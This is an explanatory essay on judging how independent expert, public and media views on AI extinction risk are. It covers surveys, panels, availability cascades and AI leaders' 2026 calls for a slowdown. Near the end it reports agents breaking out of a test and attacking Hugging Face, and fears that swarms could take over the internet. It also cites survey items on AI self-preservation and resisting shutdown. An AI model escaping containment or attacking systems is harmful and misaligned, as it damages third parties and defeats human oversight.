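In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues object to the 2023 survey on more basic grounds. They point out that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. They also think asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain they are, and prevents them from describing risks in their own terms.

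O'Donovan and colleagues ran a survey in mid-2024 that included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 percent of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent) and misinformation (8.8 percent) were more common. They conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, and that a few powerful voices have given the public a different impression.

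Wording can affect such answers. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at all *tasks* by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over all *occupations* only by 2116. The most extreme example comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study that asked members of the public about human extinction by 2100. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), the median was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When they gave odds of 1 in some number, after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues mention this study as a warning about their own results, although they think researchers' training in numbers might make them somewhat less susceptible to the effect.

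A misleading question pushes everyone's answer in the same direction. It therefore threatens a large survey more than careless or ill-informed respondents do, because their mistakes differ and can partly cancel out.

Grace gives two reasons for asking anyway. First, people often used to claim that nobody working in AI worries about extinction, which would have been very reassuring if true, but the surveys showed it was false. Second, governments deciding whether to speed up or restrict AI already rely on guesses about the future. She would prefer those guesses to come openly from many fairly well-informed people, though she warns against treating them as reliable forecasts. To see how much the wording matters, her team asks similar questions in several ways, and half the respondents read about everyday harms such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction.

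Others distrust the people who run the surveys. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes someone who criticizes the influence of effective altruism, a movement whose members have put a lot of money and work into existential risk. Grace replied that she could probably do little about that criticism, but she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI-caused extinction.

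The two surveys conflict less than they seem to. A person can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about misinformation, which is much more likely. Misinformation also ranked highest among the eleven scenarios in the 2023 survey, where 86 percent of researchers said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted "alignment and control" and "disempowerment" separately from existential risk. Together the three categories account for up to 8.4 percent of answers, almost as many as misinformation.

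The survey's sample also has problems. The researchers invited 99,516 people and analysed answers from 4,260 of them, or 4.3 percent. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent is higher because it counts everyone who started the survey.

The open question has an advantage for counting separate judgements because it didn't suggest extinction to respondents. In about 126 of the 3,718 written answers, researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. This is a small share of the field, but it may be better evidence than a thousand answers of "5 percent" from people who had never thought about the matter.

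### Expert opinion in 2025 and 2026

Grace ran another wave of the survey in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. The more recent figures come from panels that ask about different outcomes.

One is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The panel also has "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In May and June 2026 it considered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates:

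| Catastrophe happens by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030, while in the slow one it is only a capable assistant. Much of the disagreement about danger may therefore be about how fast AI will progress. Two experts who give the same answers in this table could still differ fivefold about the overall risk this century if one is sure that progress will be rapid and the other is sure that it won't.

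Another panel appeared far more alarmed. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure, 21.5 percent, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities.

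However, "catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. A million deaths is far fewer than a tenth of humanity, which is about 800 million people, and a wave of cybercrime could easily pass the financial threshold without killing anyone. The panel's answers therefore provide little evidence about the risk claim. They also aren't 18 separate warnings, because one disaster could fall under several headings.

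The panel was also selected for its interest in risk. To qualify, people needed either two years in a relevant role, for example at an AI laboratory or a safety organisation, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. About 109 other participants apparently came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. The panel included risk managers from large companies and staff of government AI safety institutes, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

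Each expert then rated only the risks they claimed to know about. This is a sensible way to use specialist knowledge, but people tend to specialise in risks they take seriously. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of selection may have raised the estimates.

### When panellists see one another's answers

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers in between. The panel completed the first round in September 2025. In October and again in November, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the reasons people had given, and could revise their own ratings.

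The later answers are, by design, not independent. Suppose a panel's first estimates run from 5 to 25 percent and average 15, and everyone moves halfway towards the average after each round. The estimates run from 10 to 20 percent in the second round and from 12.5 to 17.5 in the third. The average is still 15 and nobody has contributed new evidence, but the spread is a quarter of what it was. A reader who judged the average's precision by the spread would give it as much weight as a first-round average from sixteen times as many people.

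Supporters of the method think that its benefits outweigh this drawback. Experts can learn from one another's reasons, and because the answers are anonymous, nobody has to defer to a famous colleague. Some disagreement also comes from misunderstandings. A panellist who took "catastrophic" to mean extinction in the first round can correct the mistake in the second, which makes the average more accurate as well as narrowing the spread. Feedback improves a panel's answer only if its members use it to find errors, as Chad does when he corrects Beth's answers, rather than merely moving towards the middle.

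Even after feedback, the experts' final answers differed sharply on how likely the catastrophic outcomes were, which is the question that matters most here. An expert who has twice seen the group's estimates and reasons and still gives a very different number is like the crash investigator who rejects a colleague's report, and such dissent can carry extra weight. But the first-round answers are the right ones for counting separate judgements.

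### Agreement among language models

Shared sources can produce much closer agreement than this. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first question from the 2023 survey, word for word (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026).

| Who answered | Number | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
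| Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 | 89 | 50% | 50.5% |
| Language models, 2026 | 241 | 10% | 10.2% |

The middle 90 percent of the models' answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers. The models' answers were also consistent about the cause, with 88 percent giving loss of control over AI as the most likely one.

Developers train their models on much of the same text, including reports of the 2023 survey, so the models' close agreement is less striking than it would be among 241 people from 33 organisations. Eighteen percent of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. Anyone who had seen the first twenty answers could have predicted the next within a few percentage points, so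 by Barnett's test the next answer would add almost nothing.

Two of the findings are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive. Newer models also agreed with one another more closely than older ones did. Kauk considers whether models are beginning to understand their own abilities, but notes that newer models may simply share more training data. For now, someone who asks a chatbot about the risk and hears "about 10 percent" should not count that answer as another opinion alongside those of the researchers.

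AI researchers also learn from many of the same textbooks and papers, but they reach very different conclusions from them.

### What disagreement is worth

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people's estimates of the risk, which range from less than 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent. The lowest is from the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the highest from another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20 percent and Bengio's is 20, at least a thousand times LeCun's, although the three wrote a famous review of deep learning together in 2015. People with such similar backgrounds could hardly differ this much if their training had dictated their answers, so their disagreement is good evidence that they made up their own minds.

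But disagreement also weakens the experts' combined case. Suppose that each of three independent experts would worry with probability 0.9 if the risk claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Two worried experts then have a combined likelihood ratio of 9, enough to raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 10 percent to 50 percent. The third expert's lack of worry has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, so the reader's confidence after counting all three should be only 12.5 percent. The numbers are invented, and they make a calm expert unusually strong evidence, but they illustrate how much can depend on whether a list of eminent scientists leaves out the one who disagrees.

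A wide range of answers is also limited evidence of independence, because errors that all the experts share don't make their answers differ. If every estimate is 10 points too high, the spread is the same as it would be without that error.

The 1,321 answers to the first question had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 23 percentage points. If the shared error is typically about that large, the correlation is 0.5, and by the formula for the effective number of sources, the whole survey is worth no more than two independent researchers. It would be worth ten only if the shared error were about 8 points or less. These figures are rough because the answers are far from a bell curve. The language models' standard deviation was only 4.6 points, so a shared error of 10 points would make all 241 worth about 1.2 independent models.

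Researchers share some errors. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade before forecasters expected. The forecast for human-level AI also moved thirteen years in fourteen months, which is hard to explain unless many researchers were making a similar mistake either before or after the change. It is unknown whether they also share an error about extinction and, if so, in which direction.

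### The sceptics' reasons

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind these differences. Field drew common objections from 42 interviews with AI experts and then surveyed 111 people who worked in or studied the field. Here is how many agreed with some of the statements:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
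| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

At least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that such risks are overstated. The field would have appeared close to consensus in a poll with only the first statement, and evenly split in a poll with only the second.

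The answers tended to form two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool usually thought it would have no goals, someone could switch it off, and the risks were overstated. Those in the other cluster saw it as an agent that might resist control. So three objections from a sceptic, or three arguments from a worried researcher, may not be independent reasons, because all three could follow from a single view of what AI is.

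The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with research on AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would still seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field thinks better explanations of such ideas would help. But people who find an argument unconvincing have less reason to read about it, so the correlation can't show that knowledge causes concern.

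Unfamiliarity with the main argument for the risk claim makes both sides' opinions easier to weigh. Researchers who have never heard the argument can't have rejected it, so their lack of concern is weak evidence that it fails. If they are worried, their worry can't have come from it. But the safety specialists in Field's survey, who were the most concerned, may have learned the same arguments from the same people, since there were only about ten of them and most came through a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

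Some worry is much older than any such programme. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI pioneer Donald Michie reported in 1973. Of those who answered a question about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. The respondents could not have been influenced by Bostrom's book or the extinction statement, so their answers are independent of today's warnings. But they also had almost none of today's evidence, because modern AI systems did not exist.

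### Experts who change their minds

An expert who used to dismiss the risk and now takes it seriously is often more persuasive than one who has always been worried, and for good reason. People don't like to admit they were wrong, so it probably took strong evidence to change the expert's mind. An expert who was always worried might have said the same thing without any new evidence.

In a large field, some people will always be changing their minds in each direction, and campaigners can choose which of them to quote. To judge how much evidence these changes of mind provide, researchers have to follow a fixed group of people and count the changes in both directions.

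The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members to rate how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which electricity scores 8 and agriculture 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in mid-2025 with their answers about nine months later. About 15 percent raised their forecast by more than one point, 11 percent lowered it by more than one point, and the rest stayed within a point of their first answer.

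About 40 people came to expect a much bigger effect, and 29 came to expect a much smaller one. An article that quoted only the 40 would give the impression that most of the panel had moved the same way. Even if it had, that would not have been evidence for the risk claim, because the question was about the size of AI's effect and not about danger. All the panellists had also seen the same new models appear over those nine months, so those who raised their estimates may have been responding to the same few facts.

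## News coverage and the spread of advocates' framing

Few people have read a survey of AI researchers. The public learns what experts think mostly from the news, after campaigners choose which warnings to publicise and editors choose which to print. If they choose based on how alarming a warning is rather than how sound it is, a mistaken warning could spread concern as easily as a correct one.

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how this can happen. They start from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The shortcut works well enough if the news covers events about as often as they occur. It fails when hundreds of stories cover one event. An availability cascade is a growing public belief in a risk, driven by repetition of this sort:

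1. Campaigners choose a vivid case and bring it to journalists. Kuran and Sunstein call these campaigners "availability entrepreneurs", and think that many, perhaps most, believe what they say.
2. Journalists report the case, often using the campaigners' own material. Audiences seldom learn where it came from.
3. The case becomes easier to recall, so the risk seems likelier. People talk about it, which makes it easier for others to recall too.
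4. Doubters start to wonder what they have missed, or keep quiet so as not to seem callous. Everyone else hears fewer objections.
5. Politicians respond with hearings, emergency measures or laws. Journalists report these as further news about the risk.

Information cascades and reputational cascades play a part in steps 3 and 4. The last step is particularly misleading for anyone who counts sources. A group may supply information to members of Congress, who then hold a hearing at which the same group testifies. A newspaper reader sees what looks like a new, official source for the original claim.

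A cascade requires some people's alarm to frighten others, so Kuran and Sunstein exclude cases in which millions of people independently detect a serious risk after the same event.

### The apple scare of 1989

Alar was a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the trees longer. It contained small amounts of UDMH, a chemical that caused tumours in laboratory animals at high doses. In January 1989 the manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a two-year study of these effects. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, extrapolated from the interim results and concluded that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would develop cancer.

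The television programme *60 Minutes* presented this finding in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. Newspapers, magazines and talk shows took up the story, and the actress Meryl Streep founded a campaign group. The NRDC had planned for ordinary consumers to hear the message "from many different media outlets within a short time", so that the story would keep going without further help.

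The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed the evidence and estimated the risk at one in 111,000. It later lowered the estimate to one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the NRDC's. But by the first announcement, shops had removed apples and many schools had banned them from lunchrooms. One caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months.

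Parents reacted to the figure they had heard, and would presumably have reacted the same way whether the true risk was one in 4,200 or one in 250,000. Their alarm was therefore almost no evidence for one risk level over the other (a likelihood ratio of about 1). The claim about AI is also about the size of a risk. Someone can be right that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe but wrong that the chance is serious, and growing public concern may look the same whether or not the chance is serious.

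### Campaigns that carry true warnings

Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. Their example is global warming in a society where anyone who calls it grave is treated as a fanatic. Many people might privately agree but say nothing, and a skilful campaign could lead them to speak up.

The evidence on Alar supports the campaigners more than Kuran and Sunstein's account suggests. In *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989), the EPA explains that it proposed to ban the chemical from food because UDMH caused tumours in animals and lifetime exposure might pose an unacceptable risk. Others had also worried about Alar before the NRDC did. According to the NRDC's own account, *All About Alar*, studies had raised concerns since the early 1970s, and by 1986 the baby-food maker Gerber was refusing Alar-treated apples.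 The television programme aired three years later, so it can't have caused Gerber's decision.

The EPA's agreement with the NRDC's warning was only partly independent, since both relied on interim results from Uniroyal's research. The agency in effect gave a second reading of the same evidence, and it agreed that there was a danger but not on how large it was.

Kuran and Sunstein's longest example, Love Canal, has also become less clear-cut. In the late 1970s, residents of this neighbourhood in Niagara Falls campaigned over more than 21,000 tons of buried chemical waste. The government relocated hundreds of families, and Congress passed a $1.6 billion clean-up law. Kuran and Sunstein wrote that nobody had proved the waste ever posed a significant risk. Later studies point both ways:

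- Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008), in *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, followed 6,181 former residents and could not show any difference in overall death rates.
- Austin and colleagues (2011), in *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents*, found a significantly higher risk of premature birth among children born there before the relocation.

Reason's *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* argued that the state's research vindicated the sceptics. Clapp's *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* (2009) replied in effect that it was too early to say, because nobody could measure residents' exposure before 1978 and many residents were still young when the follow-up ended. Love Canal may have been both a cascade and a real danger.

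### Counting articles instead of sources

People could guard against the effect of repetition by asking how many separate sources the stories rely on. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five experiments that tested whether people do this. Each had 240 American adults, split into three groups of 80.

In the first experiment, one group read four invented news articles predicting that Japan's economy would keep improving and one predicting that it would not. Each article cited a different expert. The second group read the same number of articles, but all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. The third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

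The table shows how many points higher the first two groups scored than the third. If further articles citing the same expert add no evidence, the last column should contain only zeros.

| What people read | Four articles, four sources | Four articles, one source |
|---|---|---|
| News about Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax policy | +12 | +11 |
| News about Japan, after a reminder to attend to the sources | +14 | +11 |
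| The same news, among people who had said that separate sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
| News about a bear on a school campus | +23 | +4 |

People could usually pick out from a list the sources they had read about, so they had not simply overlooked the repetition. In the fourth experiment, the half of participants who had said beforehand that articles with separate sources would be more believable still gave a lot of weight to the repeated source. The gap between their two scores, 20 and 14, was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only about 80 people, so they may have discounted the repetition a little.

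These readers have a partial defence, since four journalists may all consult the same economist because that economist is the best, much as Coady's townspeople take an umbrella because they know which forecasters to trust. Yousif and colleagues made this less plausible in the second experiment by using essays by students, who couldn't have verified an economic claim. The students might still have picked the most persuasive source, but that would justify only a modest increase in confidence, not one almost as large as four separate experts would justify.

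In the one exception, four articles repeated a student's claim to have seen a bear, and readers discounted most of the repetition. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest when people can't observe the matter directly. If so, it should be close to its strongest for the danger from advanced AI. Readers can easily see that four reports of a bear rest on one sighting, but it is much less obvious that four articles about human extinction rest on one scientist's judgement.

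Other experiments show that people do understand dependence to some extent. Madsen and colleagues found in 2020 that participants rated several sources as less reliable after learning that the sources shared a background. In *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies* (2025), Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch asked people to imagine investigating a warehouse fire that one expert had already reported as arson. Most preferred to hear next from an expert who had not read that report rather than from one who had. Yet participants changed their minds by about the same amount in response to each of these two experts. The study's design may partly explain this, because everyone saw both experts' reports and had to imagine, while reading the second, that they hadn't seen the first.

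The economists Enke and Zimmermann measured the mistake more exactly in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Their participants earned money for estimating an unknown number from four computers' signals. Some saw the four signals directly. Others saw the first computer's signal and three averages, each combining that signal with one of the other three. If the signals were 100, 20, 20 and 20, their average would be 40. Someone in the second group would see 100, 60, 60 and 60, and could work out the original signals with simple arithmetic. But a person who just averaged the four messages would answer 70, because the first computer's signal is in all of them.

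Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0, for fully undoing the overlap, to 1, for ignoring it. The median score was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping messages, which corresponds to an answer of about 60 in the example. It was only 0.05 among the 47 who saw the separate signals, so poor arithmetic wasn't the main problem. Roughly doubling people's earnings lowered the median only to 0.65, but in a simpler version of the task it fell to 0.

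Most participants therefore had the skill to correct for the overlap but didn't think to use it. Enke and Zimmermann found that drawing people's attention to the underlying signals strongly affected their beliefs. Someone reading about AI usually has a harder task than any of these participants, because news stories don't include a diagram of who heard what from whom.

### What headlines do to opinions about AI

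Coverage of AI varies in tone. *The guarded engagement loop* (2026) describes a large study of news from around the world in which most headlines about AI were neutral, although negative headlines outnumbered positive ones. Prominent outlets have also played down the risk of extinction. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and a *Washington Post* article that called the danger "purely hypothetical". Doubters fall silent in the later stages of an availability cascade, but here they were evidently still speaking publicly.

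The *Nature* editorial also made a common complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant read five headlines with short lead texts about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits, except for a control group that read none. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

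The headlines about existential risk raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, roughly equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

People's concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, but the difference was just short of statistical significance after correction. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

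The rise in concern about catastrophe matters most for the argument from spreading concern. Participants were randomly assigned to headlines, and AI was equally dangerous for every group, so the headlines must have caused the extra concern in the existential-risk group. This controlled example of diffusion shows that people can become more worried about an AI catastrophe without any change in the danger.

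These readers may have been reasonable, since they may not have known that the scientists were worried. Hoes and Gilardi didn't compare sound warnings with mistaken ones, so we can't tell from their results whether sound warnings worry readers more.

The experiments also can't show how much of the public's present concern comes from the news. Each participant took part only once, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted. Outside an experiment, people may forget five headlines by the next day or see similar ones every morning for years. They also choose what to read and discuss it with friends, and either could strengthen or weaken the effect.

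The complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction had also spread through well-known publications before these experiments tested it. Counting each repetition as a separate reason to dismiss such talk would be the same mistake as counting every alarming headline as separate evidence of danger.

### Choosing a message for its effect

Framing is the choice of words, comparisons and emphasis in presenting a risk. Commentators likened Love Canal to the Vietnam War. Kuran and Sunstein think such comparisons make people more afraid than the facts justify, because people don't adjust enough for the differences. The 2023 extinction statement likewise lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison may be apt, but it gives readers a sense of scale without any evidence about AI.

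Campaigners seldom explain in public how they choose a frame, but Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) do so in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion about AI, and all four want stronger policies against AI's risks, including loss of control and extinction. They argue that the way to get such policies is to talk to the public about something other than these risks.

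Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. In their summary, they state that it was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

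News in 2025 that a teenager had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot led to a surge in online searches about AI regulation, which the extinction statement had not done. Trippenbach and colleagues explain this with the availability heuristic, which they note may also lead people to overestimate how common such deaths are. They still recommend stories of present-day harm for raising the political importance of AI, "regardless of how common they may be". This is a clear example of the reasoning Kuran and Sunstein attribute to availability entrepreneurs.

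None of this makes the campaigners dishonest. They would have as much reason to test their messages whether their warning was true or false, so the testing is not evidence either way. But if the strategy works, more people will demand regulation of AI because they fear for their jobs or their children, and their demand will not show that they agree with the risk claim.

Trippenbach and colleagues also provide evidence that repetition does not easily create fear of extinction. By their account, three years of prominent warnings had produced no mass movement. Few people searched for "AI extinction", the share who worried about losing control of AI stayed at around 60 percent, and most people ranked AI well below problems such as war and climate change. If repetition alone were enough to create that fear, concern should have risen during those years.

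There are two reasons not to make too much of this. First, a person can believe a warning and still do nothing about it, and the message test measured which messages people found compelling, not which they thought true. Second, Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate to dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Those habits would lead people to ignore a sound warning about extinction as readily as a mistaken one, so public indifference that arose this way would not be evidence that AI is safe.

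Opponents of regulation campaign too. Trippenbach and colleagues mention several new super PACs formed to help elect legislators who would avoid regulating AI. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums. An industry that stands to lose money from regulation would oppose it whether or not the risk claim was true, so its reassurances deserve the same scrutiny as the warnings. Kuran and Sunstein point out that companies also run availability campaigns, for example by publicising unusually large damages awards to build support for limits on lawsuits.

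### Following a story back to its origin

To count sources, a reader has to find out which stories have a common origin. Shared wording is often the easiest clue. The presenter of *60 Minutes* opened the report on Alar by calling the chemical "the most potent cancer-causing chemical in our food supply", and a lawyer for the NRDC used the same phrase. Two people are unlikely to arrive at those words separately. Shared wording is becoming a less useful clue because a language model can reword a press release in seconds, as ChatGPT did with Hoes and Gilardi's headlines.

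The people quoted in a story are harder to disguise. Yousif and colleagues cite an analysis of blogs that deny climate change, which found that more than 80 percent relied on one person, who claimed to be an expert on polar bears but had done no relevant research. Someone who read ten of those blogs would probably have encountered that person's opinion about eight times. Readers of AI coverage can note who made the claim in each article and count each person only once. Ten articles quoting Hinton report one person's opinion, even if each reporter interviewed him separately.

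Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct figures. Suppose that two reporters each get a statistic right 90 percent of the time, and that there are ten equally likely ways to get it wrong. If they work separately, they will both print the correct figure 81 percent of the time and the same wrong figure 0.1 percent of the time. If one copies the other, those chances become 90 percent and 10 percent. Copying therefore makes a matching error 100 times as likely, but a matching correct figure only about 1.1 times as likely.

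Hoes and Gilardi's reference list mistakenly places an earlier survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues in a journal about AI in education. The survey appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. If another paper repeated the mistake, its authors probably copied the reference.

Some errors are so natural that people make them independently, such as confusing a median with a mean, but others persist because reporters all rely on the same source. Reporters used to write every year about a rise in suicides around Christmas, although the suicide rate is not unusually high then. Kuran and Sunstein trace these stories to crisis hotlines, which had good reason to seek attention when people give most to charity, and to reporters who didn't check the claim.

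Timing can rule out where a claim came from more easily than it can establish it. A claim made before a campaign began can't have come from that campaign. But when fifty outlets run a story on the same morning, they may have received the same press release, or their reporters may all have witnessed the same event. Readers can tell which by checking what the stories cite, because reporters at an event will usually have noticed different details.

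In an invented example, 30 of 40 articles about a dangerous AI system quote one researcher's post, six quote later interviews with the same researcher, three describe a test by a separate laboratory, and one relies on internal documents that a reporter obtained. The 40 articles have only three origins, or two if the documents turn out to be the researcher's own notes.

### Reporters who check

The reporter with the documents has investigated, which the other 39 may not have done. A journalist who passes on every warning is what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, and their agreement adds no evidence that a warning is sound. A journalist's agreement does add evidence if they investigate warnings and drop mistaken ones more often than sound ones. A reporter who uncovers new facts contributes even more, because readers can weigh those facts for themselves.

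Journalists usually check something narrower than the risk claim. A newspaper may confirm that a scientist gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, or that a test of an AI system took place. That makes the quotation or the test more credible, but adds no evidence about the probability of catastrophe. When apple growers sued over the Alar broadcast, the judge ruled against them and said that a "news reporting service is not a scientific testing lab".

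Reporters sometimes publish a study's findings before other scientists have reviewed them. In 1980, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story on a leaked, government-commissioned study that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. Scientists who later reviewed the study judged it to be flawed, and every outlet that followed the *Times* had repeated the flaw.

Campaigns can still lead to better evidence than they contain by prompting an investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical* (1989) reports that, after the uproar over Alar led to a two-month EPA investigation, the agency raised its estimate of the share of the apple crop treated with the chemical to 15 percent. It also said that the short-term risks were not significant. Those findings were a better guide to the risk than the number of headlines, and they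 gave shoppers no reason to throw out their apple juice.

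## Warnings from company leaders and politicians

Reporters mostly pass on what other people know about advanced AI. The heads of AI companies may have evidence of their own, because they see new systems and read about failures before the public does. They also have more to gain or lose from what the public believes. In September 2026, within a day of one another, several of them called for slower AI development.

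### From a resignation to a call for slower progress

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced in a post that he was leaving the industry. The post drew over 110 million views. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate under such competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. Coxon said researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a rival to move faster if they stop. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10 percent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for superintelligence.

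On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

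Musk and Altman quickly agreed with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei. The links to their X posts in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) show how long they took to respond, because a post's ID number encodes the time of posting. *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported a supportive reply from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's main AI laboratory.

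| Who | Time after Amodei's post | What he wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | About 1 hour | "Dario is right" |
| Altman | About 2.5 hours | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" |
| Hassabis | By the next morning | The "direction is correct", though the details need refining |

Musk gave no reason in his three-word comment, but Altman gave several over the following days. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), he expected progress to stay rapid but thought it should be slower than possible, because safety measures are worth their significant costs. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, adds that Altman feared both losing control of powerful systems and leaving them in the hands of a few. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) gives a more commercial reason, that the public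 needs to stay confident that American companies are developing AI responsibly.

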